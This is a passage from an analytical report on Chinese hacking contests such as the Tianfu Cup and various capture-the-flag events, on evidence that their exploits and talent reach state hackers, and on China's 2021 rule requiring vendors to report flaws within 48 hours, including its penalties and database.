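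The evidence about who carried out the attacks is weaker. Reporters at first pointed to the Chinese government mainly because of who the victims were. In May 2021 MIT Technology Review's sources said the United States had collected details of how attackers used Chaos against Uyghurs. Apple had separately concluded that the contest exploit and the one in the attacks were "one and the same", according to Vumetric's *iPhone Hack Allegedly Used to Spy on China's Uyghurs* (2021). Apple's conclusion concerns only the code, and the claim that Chinese intelligence used it rests on unnamed sources and on the fact that few other governments would want to spy on Uyghurs.

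Nobody has documented how the exploit got from Zhao to the attackers. Zhao emphatically denies involvement, but he told MIT Technology Review that he could not remember who got the code after his win, which implies that somebody did. The police had a right to the flaws under the notice issued five months earlier, but the organisers or people at Qihoo 360 could also have passed the code on privately.

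Google's researchers at first wrote that an unnamed attacker had also discovered the exploit, but it is much more likely that somebody in China handed it over. Coincidence is possible, but hackers seldom made the same discoveries in those years, and here they would have had to find a whole chain at nearly the same time. An attacker who already had the chain would probably have used it before the contest too, although a group with four other iPhone chains may have been in no hurry. Whether the handover went through an official channel is still a matter of inference.

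### Exchange and VMware flaws from 2021

At the October 2021 Cup, a team demonstrated a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server that many organisations run themselves. Attackers were exploiting it three days later, according to a 2022 Microsoft report that Benincasa cites. Someone who knew only that Exchange had been hacked would have struggled to find the same flaw and build an exploit that quickly. The attackers may have received the details at or before the contest, or may already have been working on the flaw. The speed makes this case stronger evidence than Chaos, but it is weaker evidence of who was responsible because Benincasa's account does not identify the attackers.

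The VMware flaws shown at the same event took much longer to fix. VMware released patches in February 2022, nearly four months after the contest. It told customers in a note that the researchers who found the flaws had reported them to the Chinese government, as the country's law required. It later retracted the statement, which makes the note poor evidence, whether VMware got the facts wrong or regretted putting them in writing. Benincasa reports no attack that used these flaws. But if the government did have them, it had them for months before VMware released a patch.

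The 48-hour reporting rule had been in force for a month by October 2021, so a flaw from that year's Cup could have reached the state through the contest or through a report by the researcher's employer. Even proof that Chinese intelligence attacked Exchange with the contest flaw would not show that the contest had supplied it.

Benincasa also notes that the Cup and Chinese state hackers increasingly chose similar targets. The contest added virtualisation software, routers and other network devices, and more than 85 percent of the known zero-days that Chinese state groups exploited from early 2021 were in equipment exposed to the internet, such as mail servers, firewalls and routers. This is weak evidence that exploits passed from the Cup to state hackers, because anyone who wants to get into a network is likely to target such equipment, and many of the Cup's most valuable prizes were still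 for phones and browsers.

### What i-SOON's staff said about the Cup

In early 2024, somebody posted internal files on GitHub from i-SOON, a private contractor that hacks for Chinese government agencies. In one chat, its chief executive, Wu Haibo, discussed whether i-SOON could get flaws from the 2021 Tianfu Cup. According to the messages, the flaws had gone to the "public security bureau" in Jiangsu province. "The Ministry will give it to Jiangsu every year", one message reads, and the writer guessed that only "strong provinces" received them.

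HarfangLab, a French security company that analysed the leak, interpreted the chats as describing a regular process in which a ministry collects the contest flaws and distributes them to provinces for use in operations, and contractors eventually receive some of them. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who also studied the logs, told Insurance Journal that they showed the Cup was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the MPS.

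The chats are valuable because nobody wrote them for outsiders. A contractor has good commercial reasons to find out where exploits go, and the words "every year" suggest a routine rather than a single favour. The chats also mention the contest by name, which distinguishes this route from the reports that companies are required to make. No other public evidence connects the Cup to the state's hackers so directly.

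The conversation is still hearsay. Wu and his colleagues were outside the ministry, were trying to get something from it, and were partly guessing. The conversation does not show that i-SOON ever received a Tianfu flaw, or that anyone in Jiangsu attacked a target with one. It also names no exploit that investigators could look for in a real attack. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged several i-SOON employees with carrying out attacks at the direction of Chinese intelligence agencies, which China denies. The charges support the view that i-SOON worked for the state, but they provide no further evidence about the contest.

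Analysts also disagree about which ministry the chat refers to. Benincasa thinks it was probably the MSS rather than the police. MSS officers often use the police as cover, and the ministry's Jiangsu branch is known for hacking foreign companies. *Adam Kozy Testimony* (Kozy, 2022), a former FBI cyber specialist's statement to a US congressional commission, lists this cover among the MSS's advantages. Benincasa adds that the Jiangsu branch has worked from police buildings.

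The plain reading seems at least as likely. The 2018 notice directs contest flaws to the police by name, the MPS has its own offensive missions, and it took over the Cup in 2026. Benincasa's argument shows that the MSS could have used a police label, but not that it did so here. The police may also share what they receive, in which case both readings would be partly right.

The leak also suggests a less formal route. Qi An Xin, which co-organised the 2023 Cup, was both i-SOON's main contractor and its competitor, and i-SOON relied on Qi An Xin's investment to pay some departments. Qihoo 360 sold i-SOON personal data about users of its antivirus software. If the companies that field the contest teams already trade with a hacking contractor, flaws could pass between them without any ministry's involvement, though Benincasa's account of the leak does not show that this happened.

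### Smaller prizes, bigger secrets

The 2026 Cup offered about 7 percent of what the 2021 edition paid. Its total prize pool was less than half of what the Pangu Team won for its iPhone exploit. One might conclude that the Chinese state had lost interest in contests or no longer needed to pay for flaws.

Prizes were still high in 2024, however, and organisers were already keeping results secret before the police took over the Tianfu Cup. There was no Tianfu Cup that year, but another Chinese exploit contest, the Matrix Cup, offered $2.75 million, more than any Tianfu edition. It also included a challenge for AI systems. Entrants found about 100 flaws, but the organisers withheld both the targets and the results. If they had paid the full amount for those flaws alone, the average would have been $27,500, a fraction of the price of an iPhone exploit chain, so probably either many of the flaws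 were minor or the organisers did not pay out the full amount.

The 48-hour rule may not explain the small 2026 pool, although a ministry that receives company reports for free has less reason to pay $300,000 for a flaw. The rule was already in force when the 2021 Cup paid out its record sum, and the Matrix Cup came almost three years later. A report is also not a tested exploit, so the state could still find it worth paying for the extra work.

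The change of organiser explains the timing better. Cary and Benincasa observe that the Tianfu Cup had ignored the 2018 notice's clause against large prizes. Companies could do this more easily than the MPS, which helped write the notice. The notice also forbids government departments to organise commercial contests, which gives the MPS another reason to keep prizes modest. If this explanation is right, the smaller prize pool is weak evidence of how much the state values flaws.

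It may also reflect a different kind of contest. According to VPNCentral, the 2026 programme added tracks for AI agents that search for flaws and for reproducing known flaws. Building an exploit for a known flaw takes skill, but the entrant does not have to give up a secret worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. That would be useful practice for police units or contractors who attack unpatched systems, and just as useful for testing defences. But the list still included the iPhone 17 and Windows 11. Researchers with good exploits for those would have been competing for very little money, so either they withheld their best work or they had other reasons to attend, such as an instruction from their employer.

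Secrecy helps an agency that wants to use the flaws. If organisers announce that Chrome or Exchange was hacked, the vendor knows where to start looking, and if they publish the date, investigators can compare it with the dates of later attacks, as they did with Chaos. Organisers who want nothing to do with espionage also have reasons for silence. After the United States blacklisted Qihoo 360, a researcher who publicly wins a police contest might reasonably worry about being next. Chinese vendors may also dislike headlines about flaws in their own products, which had become a larger part of the target list by 2023.

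The organisers could have addressed most of those concerns by withholding names and technical details, as ordinary disclosure programmes often do until a patch is ready. They could still have published the number of flaws and confirmed that every vendor had received a report. Their silence on even these points in 2026 makes offensive use of the flaws somewhat more likely, but it is weak evidence because Chinese police bodies also keep many harmless things secret.

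## Capture-the-flag contests as a way to find recruits

The Tianfu Cup's organizers asked entrants for zero-days, but nearly all the other Chinese hacking contests are capture-the-flag. A ministry that sponsors one can use it to identify which of several thousand students are good enough to hire, though it learns little about breaking into an iPhone.

### Counting contests and people

Cary and Benincasa collected their 129 contests mainly from three websites that list such events, and stopped in the first half of 2024. They left out contests that a university holds only for its own students and contests for product ideas. The 129 contests had 554 rounds in total, and between 37 and 56 contests took place each year from 2017 to 2023. In *A Walking Red Flag (With Yellow Stars)*, a conference talk given a month before they published the report, Cary and Benincasa (2024) gave a higher total for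 a shorter period, more than 150 contests since 2017. They probably removed some before publication, though they don't explain the difference.

The national sponsors are the Ministry of Education, the CAC, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, MIIT, the MPS, the MSS and the PLA. Each supports one or two large national contests and a handful of smaller ones, often through provincial or city offices. The dataset counts these offices under their parent ministry.

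The dataset also counts a nominally non-profit research institute as part of the MSS because former MSS officers run it. The institute co-organises the XCTF League, China's largest series of CTFs, but Cary and Benincasa think this sponsorship is part of its cover work, not its intelligence work. So the dataset can list a contest under the MSS without any sign that the ministry uses it to recruit.

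Attendance is harder to count. Cary and Benincasa took figures from each contest's own website where they could, then from the listing sites, then from press reports. If a source gave only the number of teams, they assumed four people per team. That seems about right, since the 2024 XCTF qualifying rounds drew 2,987 teams and just over 11,000 people, or 3.7 per team. For years without data, they used the average of the other years.

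The totals also count people again each year they return. If ten students enter a contest and eight of them return the next year with two newcomers, the attendance figures add up to twenty, though only twelve people have taken part. Cary and Benincasa therefore describe their numbers as instances of participation. The ten largest contests have more than 100,000 such instances a year. WIRED's *Did a Chinese University Hacking Competition Target a Real Victim?* (2024) reports their estimate that about 300,000 people took part over a decade, but not how they derived it from the participation counts.

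Even the attendance figure for the biggest contest is uncertain. Cary and Benincasa give the Wangding Cup's largest single-year attendance as more than 35,000 in their summary, but as more than 50,000 in their section on the contest. The lower number also appears in their ranking of annual attendance, so they may have presented an average as a maximum in the summary.

The table lists the contests that matter most for recruitment, with what Cary and Benincasa found about each.

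| Contest | State body involved | Size | How organisers select promising entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Security Ironman Triathlon | MSS 13th Bureau, Ministry of Education | Over 300 universities (2024) | Training camp (2016), talent database (2024) |
| CTFWar | Training base co-founded by the MSS 13th Bureau | Six regional contests and a final | No formal scheme found; user profiles would make it easy |
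| Wangding Cup | MPS, State Cryptographic Administration | Over 35,000 or over 50,000 people at its peak | Police talent programme |
| Qiang Wang Cup | PLA Information Engineering University | 32 teams in the final | No formal scheme found |
| Zhujian Cup | Provincial CAC office | 200 students from 29 universities (2023) | No formal scheme found; background check on entry |

### From registration to a job offer

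A student who signs up for CTFWar's website gets a profile that records past contests, skills learned and points earned. The site teaches six kinds of hacking and has a practice range where users look for known flaws that the organisers have put back into products. It is supervised by the National Cybersecurity Talent Cultivation Base, which the MSS's 13th Bureau set up with a Beijing university in 2019. Cary and Benincasa think the profiles "likely enable" the MSS to spot talent. An official with access could sort users by score, but nobody has shown that officials do this.

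The contests then rank people. CTFWar's six regional contests feed a national final, and the Ironman Triathlon works similarly. The Qiang Wang Cup has online, in-person and elite rounds. In the elite round, each challenge is worth between 20,000 and 200,000 yuan (about $2,800 to $28,000). Prizes of that size are more typical of exploit contests, but Cary and Benincasa could not find out what the challenges were.

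Many organisers publish contest results, so an intelligence service can learn who won without being a sponsor. But Benincasa found that CTFtime, an international archive of CTF results, usually lists team members by nickname. A sponsor can see the registration forms, which connect the nicknames to real people. It can also notice a strong player on a team that finished twentieth.

The Ironman Triathlon has the best-documented selection process. Each team has four students, two substitutes, a university teacher and a mentor from industry, whom the organisers assign by lottery. At the first edition, in 2016, the organisers picked 90 students for a closed three-month training camp, where the corporate sponsors gave lectures. After a final examination, a "talent committee" recommended students to employers.

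By 2024 the rules had changed so that every team that reached the semi-finals would receive a certificate and prize money, and the organisers would enter its members in a National Cybersecurity Talent Database. These rules are on the 13th Bureau's website. WIRED writes more broadly that contest winners go into a national database, but the Ironman Triathlon is the only contest for which Cary and Benincasa cite such a rule.

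Very little is known about the database. The earliest mention the researchers found dates from 2022, in press coverage that linked it to a set of government test zones for cybersecurity education. They reason that a database meant to help companies hire should be easy to find and search, and this one is neither. The government may keep it for its own use, or it may never have come into use.

The MPS looks for candidates for its Cybersecurity Thousand Talents Program at the Wangding Cup. Membership signals to employers that somebody is exceptional and probably brings money, although the benefits are not public. Cary and Benincasa hold some of the evidence in private documents, so outsiders cannot check it fully. The 2020 winners included teams from MPS offices, companies and critical infrastructure operators, as well as universities. For many of these people, the programme would be an award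 within an existing career.

The evidence is weakest on whether contests lead to job offers. The 2016 Ironman committee recommended students to members of the China Information Industry Trade Association, which suggests the jobs were with ordinary employers. None of the contest rules that Cary and Benincasa describe provides a route to a post in an intelligence service, though a service would be unlikely to advertise one there.

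A private hacking school provides rare evidence of such jobs. *What's Cracking at the Kerui Cracking Academy?*, by Intrusion Truth, a group of anonymous researchers who identify Chinese state hackers, found that the school listed its graduates' employers. Some entries read "Mystery Unit" and "Keep Confidential". The group suspects that these graduates work for the MSS. The labels do suggest that some trainees go into secret work, but it could also be for the military, the police or a defence company.

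It is an assumption that the PLA recruits through hacking contests. Cary and Benincasa found no formal recruitment programme at the Qiang Wang Cup, and argue only that the military would be unlikely to pass up the opportunity. Yet in their conclusion they list the cup among contests that serve as "crucial talent-recruitment pipelines for security services". The cup certainly gives serving military personnel some practice, since military teams often reach the final.

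### The Zhujian Cup

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does defence research and has a top-secret clearance, held the first Zhujian Cup on 30 and 31 December 2023. The contest had a theory test, a search for flaws, and a part whose name translates as "public network-target, actual combat attack competition". Cary and Benincasa suspect that the students broke into a real intelligence target in this last part.

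Entrants had to fill in three documents, including one for ordinary personal details and a "political examination form". The political form covered the student's political and ideological conduct, punishments, and problems among close relatives or in their main social relationships. Cary and Benincasa compare it to the background check for Chinese government employees.

The third was a signed pledge. Students promised to attack only authorised targets, without damaging them or interrupting their service. They also promised to help delete the data they had acquired and the backdoors (hidden ways back in) they had put on the target system, to keep no copies, and to tell nobody about the tasks. They accepted legal responsibility if a leak that was their fault harmed the organiser "and the country".

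This makes little sense for a normal CTF, where the organisers can wipe the range afterwards. Unlike most contests in the dataset, the Zhujian Cup also did not name a company that supplied its range, and none of its sponsors is known for building ranges. Participants have posted accounts of almost every other contest, but none has posted one of the Zhujian Cup.

Cary and Benincasa acknowledge that they have "no conclusive proof" that the students attacked an actual intelligence target, but they told WIRED they were 85 percent confident of it because no other explanation made sense to them. The university and several co-sponsors did not reply to WIRED's questions.

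The deletion clauses, the missing range provider and the words "public network" are good evidence that the students attacked a real network. They don't establish that the students lacked the owner's permission, because a Chinese company or agency could have let them test its defences and would then have wanted its data returned, the backdoors removed and the findings kept secret.

Cary replies that exercises of this kind in China are called "crowd-testing", a term that does not appear in the contest's description. He also doubts that a leak from an ordinary exercise could harm the country. The first point is weak, because organisers can call a contest what they like. The second depends on whose network was involved, since a leak about weaknesses in a Chinese power company or ministry could harm the country a good deal.

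Parts of the pledge fit a domestic target better. It forbids students to disclose data about "critical information infrastructure", Chinese law's term for essential networks at home. It also calls the targets authorised, although that could mean that the state, rather than the owner, had approved the attack. An intelligence service that had just got into a foreign network would normally want to keep its access, though it might replace students' backdoors with better ones if they were clumsy enough to be noticed.

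Cary and Benincasa also point to the date, since security staff abroad are often away over New Year. But students are free then too, and the owner of a domestic network would prefer a test at a quiet time. The university has a top-secret clearance and may use strict secrecy forms out of habit. It also had a recent reason for caution, because in 2022 China accused the American National Security Agency of hacking it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022) records the accusation, which some researchers doubted.

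The contest was also unusually public for a secret operation. The university posted the forms on its website, state media covered the event, and 200 students from 29 universities knew what they had been asked to attack. An 85 percent probability that the students attacked a foreign victim therefore seems too high.

A 2014 contest at Southeast University may be a precedent. In 2015 the security company ThreatConnect found that servers associated with the contest overlapped with those used in the hack of the American insurer Anthem. The contest also coincided with attacks on an American defence company. Cary and Benincasa call this evidence circumstantial as well.

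### Hainan University and APT40

The best-documented case of a Chinese university helping a state hacking group recruit is in Hainan province. Security companies call the group APT40. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled and patient attacker, usually a state. The group has spied on maritime industries, governments and universities.

In January 2020 Intrusion Truth identified 13 companies in Hainan as fronts for a hacking group. Security Affairs reported that the companies advertised for skills better suited to attack than to defence, and that one of them, Hainan Xiandun, appeared to operate from the Hainan University library. SC Media reported that a phone number in one of Hainan Xiandun's job adverts belonged to a computer science professor at the university who had served in the PLA. According to Intrusion Truth's *Hainan Xiandun Technology Company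 is APT40*, the companies recruited hackers to break into foreign targets, and linguists to help with the attacks and translate the stolen material.

American prosecutors later made similar accusations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* describes charges, unsealed in July 2021, against three officers of the MSS's Hainan branch and a hacker at Hainan Xiandun. Prosecutors allege that staff and professors at universities in Hainan and elsewhere helped the MSS find and recruit hackers and linguists, and that personnel at one Hainan university helped run the front company, including its payroll, benefits and postal address. No court has tested these allegations, but prosecutors have access to evidence that anonymous researchers don't, and the two accounts agree on the company and on the universities' role.

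Cary and Benincasa cite another Intrusion Truth article as showing that APT40 used hacking contests at Hainan University to recruit students and find flaws, and they state this as fact in their conference talk. Neither the charges nor the press accounts of the 2020 findings mention such contests. The claim is plausible, since a professor recruiting hackers could easily have used a campus contest to choose them. But it depends on one anonymous group, whereas several sources support the account of recruitment through job adverts and university staff.

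The adverts also attracted people who could not hack. Candid.Technology's *Chinese graduates lured to work digital espionage for APT40 hacker group* reports that the Financial Times identified 140 potential translators, mostly recent graduates of public universities, who had answered Hainan Xiandun's adverts. A hacking contest would not find these people. Some of them may not have known whom they would be working for.

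### A free dinner at Real World CTF

Chinese contests also bring foreign hackers into the country. Chaitin, the company that officials had told to stay away from foreign contests, sponsors Real World CTF, an annual event with foreign entrants. Cary and Benincasa describe an American student there, whom they call Matt.

After the first day, Matt and three other foreign players went to a restaurant near the venue. Two women from the conference came in after them. Matt recognised one, who had been walking around the event with a microphone and directing people. When the four asked for the bill, they learned the women had already paid it. The women came over, asked some stilted questions, and gave Matt a scrap of paper with spaces for a phone number, an email address and two messaging accounts. He wrote down only an internet phone number. After he got home, someone sent an image file to that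 number. He never opened it, and he deleted the number from his account.

Cary and Benincasa call this a pitch from Chinese intelligence. In their account, though, nobody offers Matt anything or asks him to do anything, and the women never say whom they represent. It could have been clumsy hospitality from a sponsor that wanted foreign contacts. But organisers normally have their entrants' contact details, so the request makes more sense if the women wanted a private channel or were collecting details for somebody else. Examining the unopened image might have settled the question, especially if it contained malicious code. The approach looks suspicious, but one man's account of a single evening isn't enough to establish that Chinese intelligence was behind it.

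### The company that supplied the ranges

Beijing Integrity Tech supplied the cyber range for at least 26 of the 52 recurring contests with a CTF element, including the Ironman Triathlon, the Wangding Cup and the Qiang Wang Cup. In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had seized control of a botnet that the company ran. A botnet is a group of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely, often to disguise where an attack comes from. American agencies said this one had included more than 260,000 devices on several continents by June 2024. The FBI connected it to Flax Typhoon, a Chinese government-linked hacking group that had attacked critical infrastructure in the United States, Taiwan and elsewhere.

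The accusation concerns only the botnet, but the contests let a company that allegedly supports state hackers watch thousands of potential recruits at work. An employer can learn more from a range's records of each team's attacks than from a final score. Cary and Benincasa think the company's experience with ranges probably made its own operations more effective, though they say the extent is unclear. They give no example of Integrity Tech hiring a contestant for this work.

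A hacking contractor can also run a contest itself. i-SOON had its own CTF before its files leaked.

### Russia's Positive Hack Days

American officials have accused Positive Technologies, a large Moscow security company, of hosting recruiting events for spies. The company has held Positive Hack Days, which includes talks, CTFs and other hacking contests, since 2011. An American team won the CTF at the first event.

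On 15 April 2021 the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian information security company Positive Technologies. The company hosts large conventions where the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and the GRU, its military intelligence agency, find recruits, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021). The Treasury did not name an event, but news outlets took this to mean Positive Hack Days, as Vumetric's *Russian infosec firm Positive Technologies trying to stay positive after US sanctions* (2021) points out. That reading is natural because Positive Hack Days was the company's flagship event and drew thousands of people each year.

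Positive Technologies called the accusations groundless and specifically denied providing a venue for recruiting spies, according to Channel Futures' *Positive Technologies Calls Out 'Groundless Accusations' of Supporting Russian Spies*. SecurityWeek's *Russian Security Vendor Positive Technologies Dropped From MAPP Member List* reports that the company also stressed its openness and its customers in 30 countries. Those customers included the banks Société Générale and ING, according to another SecurityWeek report. Microsoft nevertheless removed the company from a programme that shares information about flaws with security firms.

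The Treasury published no evidence about the conventions and named no recruiter, recruit or date. It may well have had secret intelligence, but outsiders can't check the claim. The company's reply doesn't help much either, because an intelligence officer can recruit at a conference without the host's help, and having foreign customers doesn't show who was in the audience. The sanctions didn't depend on this claim, since the Treasury also accused the company of supporting the FSB more generally. By contrast, a public MSS website carries the Ironman Triathlon rule that puts semi-finalists into a database.

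### Where most entrants go

Most people who enter these contests probably already have ordinary security jobs or end up in them. China has separate contests for hospital staff, for people who protect industrial control systems, and for police academies. A hospital technician who enters the health-care contest gets practice and meets people from other hospitals who face the same problems. Students also have ordinary reasons to take part. According to a 2023 Chinese white paper that Cary and Benincasa cite, 75 percent of colleges paid students who did exceptionally well in contests, and 63 percent of institutions found contests effective for training.

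Success can also help competitors get jobs at leading security companies, according to Benincasa. Several Chinese champions have joined the research labs of large technology firms or started their own companies. Benincasa's term "civilian hackers" covers students and professionals who compete without aiming to serve the state.

Nobody has published figures on where contestants go to work, so the share who join the state is unknown, but it must be small because the contests are so large. If the 100,000 yearly participations at the ten biggest contests represent 50,000 people, after allowing for repeat entries, and state agencies and their contractors hire 500 of them, that is only 1% of entrants, though it would be a large intake of hackers for any government. Both the 50,000 and the 500 are guesses, but even a few recruits could matter a great deal. Benincasa argues in War on the Rocks that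 China relies on a relatively small pool of elite civilian hackers to find weaknesses in American products.

The ordinary job may also have ties to the state. Many of China's nationalist hackers of the 1990s and 2000s went on to found security companies or build security teams at firms such as Tencent and Huawei, according to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Private companies like these increasingly carry out cyber operations for the state. Chaitin, Qihoo 360's security business and both main range providers also supply flaws to the MSS. A contest winner who joins one of them to do normal research may therefore find flaws that reach an intelligence service, without being recruited by it.

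## China's rule that companies report flaws within 48 hours

Before September 2021, the Chinese state relied on contest entrants and volunteers to supply it with flaws. Vendors knew of many more, because they find flaws in their own products and hear about others from outsiders. The Cybersecurity Law had required vendors to report such flaws promptly to the authorities since June 2017, but it set no deadline. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the government did not collect these flaws.

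The Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (RMSV) closed this gap. MIIT, the CAC and the MPS issued them on 12 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September. Vendors must now report a flaw to MIIT's platform within two days, which commentators usually call 48 hours.

### Who has to do what

The table draws mainly on a summary by Duan and Xie, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*.

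| Group | Who belongs to it | Duty to report flaws to MIIT | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Suppliers of hardware and software | Yes, within two days | Check and patch flaws, warn users and component makers |
| Network operators | Anyone who runs a network, website or app | No | Check and repair their own systems at once |
| Researchers | People and organisations that find or publish flaws | No, but the rule encourages it | Limits on what they publish and whom they tell |
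| Collection platforms | Services that gather reports from researchers | No, but they must register with MIIT | Prevent leaks, follow the limits on publishing |

Vendors, operators and platforms must also keep a channel open for reporting flaws and store a log of the reports for at least six months.

According to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021), a vendor's duties begin when it discovers a flaw or hears of one, so a tip from an outsider counts as much as a flaw found by the vendor's own staff or an AI system. The vendor must immediately check the flaw and assess its potential damage. Two days is a short time to confirm a complicated flaw, and summaries of the rule differ on whether vendors must report unconfirmed flaws to MIIT. According to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, vendors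 must pass on every report they receive, while Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, counts the two days from detection.

If the flaw is in a component that someone else made, the vendor must tell that component's maker. It must also warn users and any manufacturers who build on its product, and help them if they need to update. The vendor must provide a "timely" patch, but the rule sets no deadline. The 2019 draft, which DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019) translates, gave vendors 90 days. DigitalEurope (2019), an industry association, objected that fixed deadlines would make companies repair flaws in the order they arrived instead of starting with the most dangerous. That is a fair objection, but with the 90-day limit dropped, vendors have a fixed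 deadline only for reporting flaws to the state, not for giving users a patch.

Lawyers disagree about whether operators, which include almost any company with a website, must report flaws to the government. Linklaters' *US-China Tech* finds no binding duty to do so and no penalty for staying silent, which matches Duan and Xie's table. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, apply the 48-hour limit to operators. Cary and Del Rosso also think companies must report flaws in products they merely use. On this stricter reading, a hotel would have to report a flaw it noticed in its booking software.

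MIIT's *Guarding Against Major Cybersecurity Risks* (2021), an official explanation in a Chinese newspaper, supports the narrower reading because it applies the 48-hour deadline only to vendors. Operators do have to report security incidents, such as break-ins, under the Cybersecurity Law.

### What a researcher may do with a flaw

Many accounts of the rule say that every researcher must report flaws to the state within two days. *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (Schneier, 2021) says that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government, and *Chinese government issues new vulnerability disclosure regulations* (Paganini, 2021) says much the same. Margin Research's *China's Cyber Laws and Regulations* first says that whoever discovers a flaw must report it, but then explains that researchers are free to contact the vendor, who must inform MIIT.

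Only the second version fits the rule. Article 6, as quoted in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, "encourages" people to tell vendors about flaws and encourages vendors to pay those who do. According to Duan and Xie, the rule also encourages reports to MIIT, the police, CNCERT/CC and the centre that runs the MSS's flaw database. Cary told The Record that researchers "have to disclose" their finds to the government, but Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge in their study that the rule does not expressly require this.

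What the rule does instead is restrict the alternatives. A researcher may not:

- publish a flaw before the vendor has dealt with it, unless they have assessed the case with the vendor and reported it to MIIT and the MPS;
- publish a flaw without also publishing a fix or a way to guard against it;
- release programs or tools made for attacking systems through flaws;
- exaggerate a flaw's danger, or use it for fraud or extortion;
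- publish details of flaws in systems that an operator is currently using;
- publish flaws during major national events without the MPS's approval;
- give an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the vendor.

Cary and Del Rosso interpret the third item as a ban on proof-of-concept code, which researchers write to show that a flaw is real. Duan and Xie's narrower wording covers only tools made specifically for harmful activities. But a good demonstration can need little more work to become an exploit, so a cautious researcher would keep it private.

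Suppose a researcher in Shanghai finds a flaw in a Chinese router. They can't publish it or share it with a colleague in Berlin. They can report it to the manufacturer, perhaps for a reward, but the manufacturer must then send the details to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within 48 hours. The state learns of the flaw even though the researcher never contacted it. To prevent that, the researcher would have to keep quiet or choose a product whose vendor does no business in China.

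Foreign bug-bounty platforms are in an awkward position because they are neither the vendor nor Chinese. Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer bug bounties, told The Record that platforms that complied to keep their Chinese researchers would probably have to hand over flaws within two days. She said this would create "a backdoor straight to the Chinese government", even for flaws in non-Chinese companies' products. Her warning goes further than the duties Duan and Xie list, which require platforms to register but not to forward each report.

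Several of these restrictions are ordinary good practice. Coordinated disclosure, for example, also discourages publishing a flaw before it is patched. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs an American think tank, told The Record that the rule partly turns such norms into law, but he was more troubled by the compulsory report to MIIT. The limits on sharing flaws with foreigners also have little to do with protecting users, and neither do the limits on publishing during national events, since attacks continue during those events.

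Margin Research points out that a researcher who keeps quiet about a flaw could still be made to hand it over, because the National Intelligence Law obliges citizens and organisations to assist intelligence work. But an intelligence officer would first have to know, or guess, that the researcher had found one. The RMSV gives the state a steady flow of flaws without anybody having to ask.

### Alibaba and Log4j

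The best-known enforcement case seems at first to contradict the narrow reading. Alibaba's Chen Zhaojun told Apache about the Log4j flaw in November 2021, more than two months after the RMSV took effect, but Alibaba did not report it to MIIT in time. In December, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business over this, according to a ZDNet article that Cary and Del Rosso cite. They infer from the case that people who find flaws in other companies' code also have to report them.

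Alibaba had not made Log4j, and telling Apache was legal because the ban on informing foreigners exempts the product's vendor. But Alibaba was also a vendor, and many products contained Log4j. If its cloud services were among them, Alibaba had a flawed component in its own product, and the RMSV required it to warn the component's maker, which Chen did, and to report to MIIT.

The partnership may also explain the punishment. Companies that work closely with the ministry could have accepted obligations beyond those in the rule, and suspending a partner is an obvious response if it breaks its agreement. On either explanation, the case doesn't show that independent researchers who sell no products have a duty to report flaws.

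The rule has probably still changed behaviour. A Chinese company whose staff find a flaw in someone else's software now has good reason to tell MIIT, whether or not the rule requires it. If Alibaba had reported the Log4j flaw to MIIT within two days, the ministry would have known about it well before Apache had a patch.

### Fines before and after January 2026

The penalties come from the Cybersecurity Law, which China's legislature amended in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The table compares the 2021 maximum fines for organisations, from Duan and Xie, with those in the amended law, from CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). It leaves out operators of critical infrastructure, who face separate fines.

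| Breach | Maximum in 2021 | Maximum since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor fails to fix a flaw, tell users or report it | 500,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan; 10 million if the consequences are exceptionally severe |
| Operator fails to deal with a flaw | 100,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan; 10 million if the consequences are exceptionally severe |
| Researcher or platform breaks the rules on publishing | 100,000 yuan | 1 million yuan; 10 million if the consequences are exceptionally severe |
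| Anyone attacks systems or supplies tools for doing so | 1 million yuan | 1 million yuan |

For the last of these offences, the police can also detain individuals for up to 15 days. People they punish cannot hold key cybersecurity jobs for five years, or for life if they are convicted of a crime.

A vendor's maximum fine has risen twentyfold, to about $1.5 million, but this applies only to disasters, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. A vendor that fails to report a flaw still gets a warning and an order to correct the failure. It is fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $74,000) only if it refuses or if harm results. The manager responsible can be fined up to 100,000 yuan.

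The law punishes careless publication of flaws more severely than failure to report them. Officials can fine a researcher or platform at the first warning, and in serious cases close its website or revoke its business licence. The article on vendors includes no such power. A large software company could easily afford the fines for not reporting, so it has more to fear from losing the goodwill of Chinese regulators and customers.

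The amendment did not change the 48-hour limit. The law still requires vendors to report "promptly" and leaves the details to regulations. Yin and colleagues list the limit among the rules that apply in 2026.

### Inside the ministry's database

Reports go to MIIT's Cybersecurity Threat and Vulnerability Information Sharing Platform, or NVDB. The ministry's Cybersecurity Management Bureau operates it, and four state research and testing centres help oversee it. As of 2023, Cary and Del Rosso found five databases beneath it:

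- general network products;
- industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations;
- Chinese-made technology that the government uses;
- internet-connected vehicles;
- mobile apps.

These are probably not fully separate, because they use the same system for granting access and some of their login pages lead back to the main platform. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can use the main platform, so a foreign vendor needs somebody in China to file its reports. The platform is available only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

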